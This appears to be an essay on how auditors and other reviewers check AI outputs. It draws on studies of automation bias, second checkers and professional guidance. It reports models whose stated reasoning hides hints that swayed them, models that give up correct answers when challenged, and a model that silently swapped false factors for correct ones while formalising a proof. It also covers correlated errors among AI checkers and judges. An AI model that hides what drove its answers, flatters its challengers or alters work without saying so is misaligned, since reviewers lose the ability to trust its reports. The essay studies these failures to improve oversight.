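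People can find a document useful without catching more errors with it, and the experiment made the documents unusually easy to reach. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues discuss, people had to follow links to outside pages, and they clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. But when Warren and colleagues piloted their experiment without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers had to change the task to bring attention back to the AI.

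The auditor should therefore ask where the 3% comes from before she asks for reasons. If the tool shows her the line in the records and its column heading, she may see the word "monthly" for herself.

### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

An explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers on the fact-checking experiment, separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them). A readable, persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and may then give people unjustified confidence or hide how the model fails.

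One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to influence its answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently affected it. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date.

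Researchers can also alter a model's reasoning and see what happens to the answer. The experiments in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* included replacing the reasoning with filler text and rewording it. The content of the reasoning seemed to matter, since the results suggested that the benefit did not come merely from extra time to compute or from the phrasing. But on most tasks, reasoning became less faithful as models grew larger and more capable. This work predates today's reasoning models, so it cannot show whether the trend has continued. How to measure faithfulness is also unsettled, and part of Sun's thesis tests whether the existing measures are reliable.

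A reviewer can still check the claims in the stated reasoning. If the tool writes "churn is 3% a year", she can compare that with the records, whether or not the claim helped produce the 970. She can learn much less from what the explanation leaves out, because the tool could have copied 970 from an old forecast in her files and produced the same arithmetic afterwards.

She can also run a version of the hint test herself. If she wrote in her prompt that management expected about 970 subscribers, she can delete that remark and ask again in a new conversation. A different answer would suggest that the remark influenced the first one, even if it didn't appear in the explanation.

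### When the model gives in

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the tool about it, but the model may then change a correct answer just because the reviewer questioned it.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven kinds of classification task and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. Every model became less accurate, by 17% on average, which means that each gave up some correct answers.

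Challenging a model's answer can also correct it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions. The researchers disputed each answer, arguing for a wrong one if the model was right and for the right one if it was wrong. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, moving to a right answer in about 44% and to a wrong one in about 15%. Objections that cited sources were the most likely to make a model give up a right answer. The corrections depended on the researchers already knowing the right answer, and an auditor who knew it would not need to ask the model.

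The companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to a tool in use in late 2026. A firm can measure its own tool by challenging outputs that it already knows to be right or wrong. Suppose ten outputs in a hundred are wrong, and that when challenged the tool withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. It will withdraw six wrong answers and 27 right ones. A withdrawn answer therefore has only an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 6% for an answer the tool keeps. Withdrawn answers are more likely to be wrong, but a reviewer who accepted every withdrawal would discard 27 right answers to remove six wrong ones.

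The wording of the challenge also matters. "Isn't 970 too high?" reveals which answer the auditor wants. She can avoid this by asking, "Which period does the 3% cover, and which line of the records shows it?" The reply should also give her something to look up. If the line reads "monthly churn", she can reject the 970 whether or not the tool corrects it.

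## How to make a check independent of the output

Verification is independent when its evidence comes from outside the output and the system that made it. An auditor who finds the words "monthly churn" in the company's records has independently checked the tool's forecast of 970 subscribers, because the tool did not write those records. Most people would also call it checking if she only asked the tool whether it was sure, but that answer would come from the system that made the forecast.

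A check can use separate evidence, judgement or methods. The auditor can use the company's bank receipts instead of the figures she gave the tool, or decide what the answer ought to be before she sees the tool's. To check the subscriber forecast by a separate method, she could count how many of the people who subscribed a year ago still pay, which doesn't require knowing what the 3% meant. If only about 694 in every 1,000 still pay, the 970 looks badly wrong.

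A check can easily lose its independence. Suppose an AI summary of board minutes leaves out a lawsuit, and a reviewer is checking it. Once she has read the summary, she will tend to look in the minutes for the topics it covers, so her judgement is not entirely her own. If she opens only the passages it cites, she is relying on evidence the tool selected, and she will miss the page about the lawsuit. If she asks the same model whether the summary is complete, it may miss the lawsuit again for the same reason.

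A check can also look more independent than it is. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people could judge an AI system's verdicts by reading the same two documents the system had used. The researchers had hidden where the documents came from, and some participants tried to guess how reliable the sources were. A careful reader could catch the system misreading a document, but would struggle to notice if it had the wrong documents.

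### What a second checker adds

Suppose two people check the same outputs and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of the errors (20% of 20%). That is a big improvement for one extra reader, but it depends on their misses being independent.

Let p be the share of errors that each checker misses, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is then

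p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term, p², is the 4% of errors that both checkers would miss if they were independent. The second, ρp(1 − p), is the additional share they both miss because their results are correlated. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, p(1 − p) is the variance of one checker's results, and multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which measures how much the two checkers' results vary together. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8%, so 12% of errors get past both checkers.

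| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A weaker second checker can be more useful than a stronger one when the weaker one's misses are independent of the first checker's. If the first checker misses 20% of errors, a colleague who independently misses 40% brings the joint miss rate down to 8%. A colleague who misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, brings it down to 12%.

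Even when checkers work separately, their misses can still be correlated because the same errors are hard for both. Suppose half the errors are so easy that everybody catches them, and each checker misses 40% of the hard half, or 20% of all errors. Two checkers who never speak to each other will both miss 16% of the hard errors, which is 8% of all errors, so their correlation is 0.25. The missing lawsuit is an extreme case, where a second or third person reading only the summary will hardly help.

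### Answering before the machine does

The FRC suggests that a review may involve "forming an independent view" and comparing some or all of the output with it. For example, if a tool has listed the risks of misstatement in a company's accounts, the auditor might identify the risks herself. The FRC's guidance does not specify whether she should do this before or after reading the tool's list. The order probably matters, because reading the list first makes it harder to think of risks the tool missed.

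Cognitive forcing is one way to enforce this order. As Warren and colleagues describe it, people see the same information as the AI system and must make their own prediction before they see the system's. Much of the research on this goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One group had to decide first and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Only one of them made people answer first, so the combined result doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

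Tests with language models have been less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues list one by Ashktorab and colleagues, in which people wrote answers based on source material with help from a model that sometimes hallucinated. Some participants had to come up with their own answer or read the source before they saw the model's answer. These steps did not always offset the damage from the hallucinations, partly because people often added the model's text to their own instead of choosing between them. An auditor who has listed eight risks herself could easily do the same and add two that the tool invented.

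Bo and colleagues, also in that review, tried a gentler method with law school admission test questions and numerical estimates. The model's advice implied an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the last step. This and the other measures they tested reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. In signal detection terms, the measures may have moved the doubt threshold more than they improved sensitivity.

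Answering first also takes time. An auditor who reads three hundred pages of minutes before opening a two-page summary saves no reading. That matters less in the FRC's example, where she has to read the minutes anyway. But if she reads them first to form her own judgement, she can't use the tool to guide her attention as she reads. She could compromise by first reading the minutes of three of the year's twelve meetings and noting what matters in them. But if she picks the three at random, she has only a one in four chance of including the March meeting where the directors discussed the lawsuit.

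Duplicating a tool's work in full is expensive, but firms can do it for a while. According to the FRC, when a firm gives a new tool to a few teams before certifying it, those teams often also carry out the ordinary procedure in full. Comparing the results shows how often the tool and the people disagree, which can help the firm decide how much checking to require later.

The method is also unpopular. Participants in the 2021 experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A firm that demands a written prediction before every AI output will annoy its staff, and some may start to write down whatever comes to mind first. It would be more sensible to ask for a prediction only where a wrong answer could do real harm.

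### Using AI as the checker

A second model is an obvious alternative to human judgement, which can be slow and unpopular. The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, because different models may have different capabilities and biases. It adds that even a single model can meaningfully review its own output if the second prompt gives it different priorities. Both suggestions are plausible, but the guidance includes no measurements to support them.

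For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified claims about causes. His first set proved too easy for AI models, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting something a reader would need. In one paper, for example, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Between March and June 2026, he ran the papers through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and through two commercial review tools.

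The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using different systems helped a great deal. Running the same model three times found no further errors, but the reruns apparently repeated the same instructions, so they do not rule out the FRC's idea of changing the priorities.

Litvak fairly calls the systems only partly correlated, but their misses still overlap a lot. The eleven systems he compares each missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Together they should therefore have caught all 100, but they missed seven.

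All seven were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system raised the possibility that some were unreported. He mentions an earlier benchmark in which models were bad at identifying what was missing from a document even when they had the original to compare. His own systems received only the edited papers, so adding more systems could not supply the missing evidence.

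Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is hard to say how useful the best system would be in practice. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, which means up to 441 comments matched no planted error. Some of these may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and some may have been nonsense. The model cost about four cents per planted error caught, but a person who spent two minutes on each comment would need 17 hours to review them all. The count of 71 is also approximate, because an AI judge matched comments to errors and Litvak checked only a few of its decisions. Still, he cites a similar experiment across eight subject areas in which the best system found 71.6% of planted errors.

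### When models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. In one of their data sets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%.

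Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong. A firm that buys the two best models, one to write and one to check, may therefore get a less independent check than it would from two mediocre ones, though it will also have fewer errors to catch.

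ρ depends on how often two checkers fail on the same item, while the 60% is how often their answers match when both have failed. A reviewer who asks two models the same question needs to know both figures, because she would notice a problem if their wrong answers differed. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time. If they fail independently and choose among three wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on has a 2% chance of being wrong. If ρ is 0.5 and they match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the chance is 9%.

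Models that mark other models' work have the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. In some cases it overrated models from its own company by a wide margin. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A firm that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one should expect false alarms on questions that only the expensive one can answer.

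This problem appears to persist in more recent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only by marking the models' answers. A firm that does not know which model is best might still do better with a vote than with a model picked at random.

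Some of the agreement between models comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at how 37 older models answered more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, every model's answer was marked wrong. All 37 models chose the same answer on one of these 160 questions, and 36 did on six others. In at least some of these cases, the question or its official answer was faulty. So if several models agree on an answer that differs from the reviewer's, she has a reason to recheck her own, but not to adopt theirs.

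### Checks that need no trust in the author

Some checks work the same way whoever wrote the answer. Suppose a tool claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, the first expression is 1 and the second is −1, so the claim is false, however confidently it was worded and however reliable the tool has been. (The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).) A match at one value would not have proved the claim. Both expressions are 0 when x is 1, so a reviewer who tried only that value would have missed the error.

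Recomputing a total and running a program are both independent checks. If a tool has written code to add up unpaid invoices, the auditor can run it on ten invoices whose total she has worked out by hand. She has to run it herself, because a tool's report that the code works is only another output. The test covers only the cases she tries, so ten ordinary invoices will not show how the code handles a refund or an invoice in dollars. Code can also run without errors and still do the wrong calculation, like the causal analyses that ran but gave the wrong estimate.

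Mathematicians have a stricter kind of independent check. A person or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer can check every step on its logic alone, whoever wrote it.

A large release of AI mathematics shows the difference this makes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by an unreleased model. Infobae's later article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, so the three were not independent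 of one another. It is unclear who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing OpenAI, credits an internal audit.

Results without a Lean proof need human readers, and few people can read them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae reports that he considered seven relevant and that one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

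Asking a model about a result is no substitute for having someone read the proof or checking it in Lean. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination" when asked about the release. The model may have been right, or it may have failed to follow the proof. A mathematician would have to read the proof to find out.

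### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. For example, a theorem about every number above ten and below five is true but worthless, because there are no such numbers. Someone who understands the subject has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and check that the code adds no extra assumptions and does not use "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step.

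A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the polynomial above. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The conclusion is true, but the argument used the false factors. When they asked the model to turn that argument into Lean, it used the right factors without flagging the change and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean version passed might have assumed that the original argument was sound.

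The same gap exists in a proof that almost nobody can check by eye. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the paper. In one step of the paper, controlling m + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control m derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker by a somewhat different route.

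GPT-6 Astra found the same mismatch, but the researchers had already told it that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement alone would have meant little. The reply was useful because it gave the page of the paper and the lines of code, which anyone could compare.

The result may still be true. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who uses the m + 4 estimate in her own work is relying on prose that the Lean proof does not cover.

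Better translation software cannot remove the problem entirely. No algorithm can decide whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem), and Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder. So no software can translate every possible text faithfully, but people can still compare one paper with its code line by line, as the three of them did.

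They could do so because OpenAI had published both. On 26 October the company announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then no one else can check it.

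## What makes reviewers act on a doubt

A doubt about an AI output has no effect unless someone acts on it. Auditing researchers treat having a doubt and acting on it as separate steps, following a model that Mark Nelson published in 2009 with his definition of scepticism.

In Nelson's model, the evidence and the auditor's knowledge, traits and incentives all shape her sceptical judgement, which is her view that something may be wrong. A sceptical action is what she does about it, such as running another test or telling her manager. A second set of pressures determines whether the judgement leads to an action, and the same kind of pressure can work in opposite directions at the two steps. For example, fear of missing a fraud may make her suspicious, while fear of going over budget keeps her quiet. She also needs knowledge at both steps, some to see that a summary of board minutes seems to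 lack detail, and more to know which document would resolve her doubt.

A firm whose reviewers let errors through therefore has to find out whether they are missing the errors or noticing them and not acting. Reviewers who see nothing wrong need better evidence or more knowledge. Another course on how language models fail will not help much if reviewers see the problem and let it go.

### Doubts without consequences

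In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured the two steps separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. They had told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

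The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. This gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a doubt threshold of about 0.7, meaning they could tell bad scores from good ones moderately well but were reluctant to object. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. They also failed to doubt some outputs because they didn't know enough about the subject. In the first round, all 12 accepted a biology video that put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, a mistake the AI judge caught. One of the 12 said they did not know enough to judge.

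The experts seldom changed their own scores, whether the AI's score was a planted error (21% of the time) or correct (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. These experts may still have been acting on their doubts, because they had already scored the videos themselves and had good reason to keep their scores if they thought the AI was wrong. An auditor who doubts a summary can keep to her own judgement in the same way only if she has first made her own list of what matters in the minutes.

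The effect of the revisions is less clear. The researchers report that 17% of revised ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one. Taken literally, that is about 11 of the 66 revisions. But they compare this figure with a share of all ratings, and if it is also a share of all 312 ratings, about 53 of the 66 revisions went the wrong way. The revisions on correct scores were also oddly concentrated. No expert revised their rating on 81% of those scores, so about nine in ten experts must have revised on the remaining 15 or so, which is hard to explain if they worked alone.

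Liu and colleagues, whose experiment Blanchard and colleagues review, found a clearer case of people doubting an answer but not acting on the doubt. They inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The people who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip understanding the task. They also hesitated over misinformation and then accepted it.

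### Warnings, weak spots and sources

General warnings that a tool can be wrong are easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find that they have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, showing medical students the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how much of ChatGPT's advice they took when reasoning about diagnoses. Bo and colleagues' experiment with implied answers also tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. The disclaimer also reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but people in some groups became more confident after relying on the model when they should not have.

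An identical notice on every output may lower a reviewer's doubt threshold, but it doesn't show her which outputs are wrong or where to look.

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail are more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people such descriptions while they spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Across 225 participants, the descriptions helped people notice the AI's errors and rely on it more when it was accurate. The study dates from 2023 and tested classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to long documents written by a language model.

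For the board minutes, a description might be "this tool often misses legal disputes discussed under another heading". That would give the auditor a reason to look for a lawsuit the summary never mentions. Descriptions also help when time is short. Suppose ten of the 100 points in a long summary are wrong, and six of those ten are among 20 points of a kind the tool is known to handle badly. An auditor with time to check 20 points would find two errors on average if she chose at random, and six if she followed the description. She would still miss the other four, and might read those points less carefully because she expects errors elsewhere. The firm also has to test the tool before it can write the description, and again when the supplier changes the model.

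A cue can also vary from one answer to the next. In another study from the review, Steyvers and colleagues made a language model's explanations reflect its internal confidence in each answer. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

Citing sources works differently, by making an answer easier to check once the reviewer wants to. Sunnie Kim and colleagues first listened to people think aloud as they used a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a preregistered, controlled experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong, and ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contained visible inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete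 without making it easier to evaluate. That fits the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people with a written explanation used the documents less.

### Penalties for finding nothing

A reviewer's supervisor may not welcome her doubts. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, which Schaefer and Brazel wrote for the IAASB, summarises research from 2013 to 2015. In one set of experiments, Brazel and colleagues found that audit supervisors judged sceptical staff by results. The supervisors rewarded an auditor who followed up an inconsistency and found a misstatement. If the inconsistency had an innocent explanation, they gave her a significantly lower evaluation, even if she had kept them informed and they had approved the extra work.

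Judging scepticism by results is a bad method, because most reasonable doubts about a fairly good tool will find no error. If ten outputs in a hundred are wrong, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a middle doubt threshold makes about 28 challenges, 20 of which find nothing. If the firm buys a better tool that errs twice in a hundred and she keeps the same threshold, 22 of her 24 challenges will find nothing. A supervisor who marks by results would rate her lower for the same work. She has some reason to challenge less when errors are rarer, but her supervisor's annoyance is a poor guide to how much less.

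Getting the supervisor's approval first did not solve the problem in these experiments. A firm could instead have the supervisor grade each challenge before anyone knows the result, based on whether the doubt was reasonable and whether the test suited it.

Time pressure discourages reviewers from acting on a doubt. According to Schaefer and Brazel, when American regulators brought forward the deadline for companies' annual reports in the 2000s, the quality of reported earnings suffered where auditors had to finish sooner. Audit partners who had been through the change said the pressure may have limited scepticism. In another survey, by Persellin and colleagues, auditors said they often worked past the point where they thought quality began to suffer, and 40% said their judgement began to be impaired. This evidence is mostly auditors' own impressions, and overworked auditors have an interest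 in saying that their workload harms quality.

An AI tool could relieve this pressure or make it worse, depending on how much time the firm cuts from the budget. If the tool saves six hours of reading and the firm cuts six hours, an auditor who spends an hour resolving a doubt goes an hour over budget. If the firm cuts only four hours, she has time to resolve it.

### Tests that somebody else designed

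Reviewers may also act less on a warning if they had no part in the work that produced it. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) gave 173 Dutch auditors a case in which a company's sales had grown as expected, but one of five charts showed that its staff numbers, premises and similar measures had fallen sharply. This mismatch is a warning sign of fraud.

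Some auditors helped develop the charts. They wrote down what data they would use, read how many hours they had supposedly spent on the work, and drew one of the charts that contained no warning. Others learned that a colleague, Sam, had made the charts, and some of them also got a memo about the work Sam had put in. All the auditors then saw the same five charts. Everyone worked under a tight budget with a deadline approaching.

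| How the auditor got the charts | Decided on further testing | Followed up or reported the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in developing them | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited them | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The auditors in the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the warning sign, but they did differ in what they did about it. Nelson's model allows for this gap between noticing and acting. The comparison between developing and inheriting rests on only 69 people, and the difference on the second measure could easily be due to chance. The memo clearly helped on the second measure but not on the first.

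Another group worked from the raw figures without charts. Of these auditors, 53% followed up or reported the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who inherited charts. They spent about four minutes longer on the data than the auditors who had helped develop charts.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. Auditors who helped develop the charts rated their ownership at 4.7 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for those who inherited them. Those who helped develop them were not significantly more likely to notice the warning, though they should have been if the work had also made them think harder about the data.

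The charts in this experiment were correct, so an auditor who felt responsible for them had a reason to take the warning in them seriously. If a chart were wrong, feeling ownership of it could do harm, because she might defend her own work. It is unclear whether someone who writes a prompt and gets back a finished analysis feels that she developed it or inherited it. Li and colleagues expect auditors to inherit most AI-based tests from central teams. If so, a short note on how the firm built and tested the tool would take little effort to try, and it could also describe where the tool tends to fail.

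Using AI could also weaken the wish to do the job well. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that it reduces autonomous motivation, the willingness to do something out of choice rather than for a reward or under orders. They reason that auditors who hand work to a model have less control over that work, learn less from it and deal less with colleagues. Their paper proposes two experiments and reports no results.

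In the first experiment, junior auditors would either work on a bank's allowance for loan losses themselves or have an AI system do it, then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors would move on to another audit task, but some would first rank what they find rewarding in their work. If the theory is right, the ranking should improve judgement most among those who used AI. Peters's earlier working paper gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because he found no evidence that reduced scepticism towards automated work carried over to the next task.

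### What the profession asks of the person who signs

The FRC, a British regulator, holds the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, fully responsible for the audit's quality, even when they use AI tools. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), staff who review AI outputs must apply professional scepticism, understand the main risks of the particular tool, stay alert to automation bias and have the competence to identify deficiencies. The duty to understand the particular tool's risks comes closest to the descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested.

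The FRC also treats the reviewer as a possible source of error. Some AI agents stop at set points so that a person can decide whether the agent should continue. If the reviewer does not understand the task's purpose, lacks technical knowledge or is prone to automation bias, their decision can make the output deficient.

The ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, expects audit firms to have AI policies and to train staff in them. Its *Artificial intelligence in audit work* (2026) says the policies and training should explicitly emphasise individual and team responsibility. The ICAEW's monitoring visits suggested that auditors' use of AI was still very limited, but it worries that staff who use chatbots at home will use them at work without permission, so it wants reviewers to watch for unauthorised use. A reviewer who thinks a colleague wrote a memo will judge its fluent prose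 as the colleague's work and have no reason to look for invented sources.

CCAB's *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a consultation draft from June, contains the most detailed duties for individuals. CCAB represents five accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland, including the ICAEW. It planned to discuss the draft and the responses at an online event on 25 September 2026, according to PQ Magazine's *CCAB launches AI Hub*.

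Under the draft, using AI does not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility. She must check the sources an AI tool quotes, and must not recklessly put her name to outputs without adequate validation. If she later finds that she has put her name to something false, she must take steps to dissociate herself from it. She should also challenge inappropriate uses of AI and escalate her concerns where necessary.

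CCAB addresses some of the pressures that stop people acting on a doubt. It classes pressure to meet a deadline with unchecked AI output as an intimidation threat, and relying on a tool to cut costs at the expense of quality as a self-interest threat. If safeguards cannot reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must decline or stop the work. A junior can cite this guidance when her manager wants the summary in ten minutes, but she still has to refuse someone who will later evaluate her.

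CCAB also warns of over-reliance on systems a firm helped to design. This is in some tension with the finding that auditors act more readily on tests they helped to develop. A firm could reconcile the two by involving reviewers in the design and having someone else test whether the tool works.

Other parts of the draft resemble the general warnings that had little effect in experiments. CCAB tells accountants never to take an AI output at face value and always to verify its accuracy. This advice applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help an accountant who is short of time decide which outputs to check first.

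The draft also shows that a conscientious review can miss visible errors. CCAB combined versions produced by several AI tools, then had its ethics group and technical specialists from each member body check the result. The published text still has typos where accountants are asked to ensure that AI agents do not "beach" ethical principles, and to explain to clients any limitations on the use of "the took". These slips are harmless and look more human than artificial, but a close reader could have seen them, whereas close reading would not reveal a missing lawsuit.

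### Invented citations in court

Courts have been harsher than professional bodies, because lawyers keep citing cases that do not exist. Blanchard and colleagues list several decisions. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had cited six invented cases. In 2024 a British Columbia court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files after she submitted cases invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute. In 2025 an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to show why she should not be held in contempt. By December 2025, when a federal court in Oregon ruled on another case, courts were treating false citations as a professional failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool.

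The order to audit the files is an unusual penalty because it also checks the lawyer's work. It can find fabrications she has already filed, whereas a fine might make her more careful next time.

Invented references have also cost an accounting firm money. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the federal government the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000, for a report on a system that penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that do not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his own university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used generative AI, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

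Rudge knew the field well enough to doubt that the book existed as soon as he saw the title, and he could say so without missing a deadline or losing a fee. Anyone at Deloitte could have searched for the title in a library catalogue, but they would have needed a reason to do so.

### Whether a named person checks better

Naming a responsible person ensures that somebody has to answer for a failure, but there is less evidence that it makes that person check better. In 2000, Skitka and two colleagues tested the effect of accountability in a simulated flying task with automated help. Participants made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the regulators' approach, though the experiment predates language models and its participants had no supervisor pressing them to avoid delays.

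Accountability can also make auditors less sceptical. In a survey by Westermann and colleagues, summarised by Schaefer and Brazel, auditors said that inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. The benefit of an inspection may disappear if the auditor's main concern becomes producing paperwork for the inspector. A reviewer who must tick a box to confirm that she has checked an AI output is accountable only for ticking it, which she can do without opening the minutes.

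The court cases do not show how well sanctions prevent AI hallucinations in filings. Lawyers were responsible for their filings long before ChatGPT, and a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite still listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. But nobody knows how many filings used AI, or how many more hallucinations there would have been without the sanctions. The database also omits hallucinations that no one noticed.

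A named reviewer can act on a doubt only if she has the means to do so. The OCC's framework for American banks requires expertise, information, authority and capacity. If a partner has an hour to approve a summary of three hundred pages and no access to the minutes, naming her as the reviewer makes her the person to blame for errors without making the summary any more accurate.

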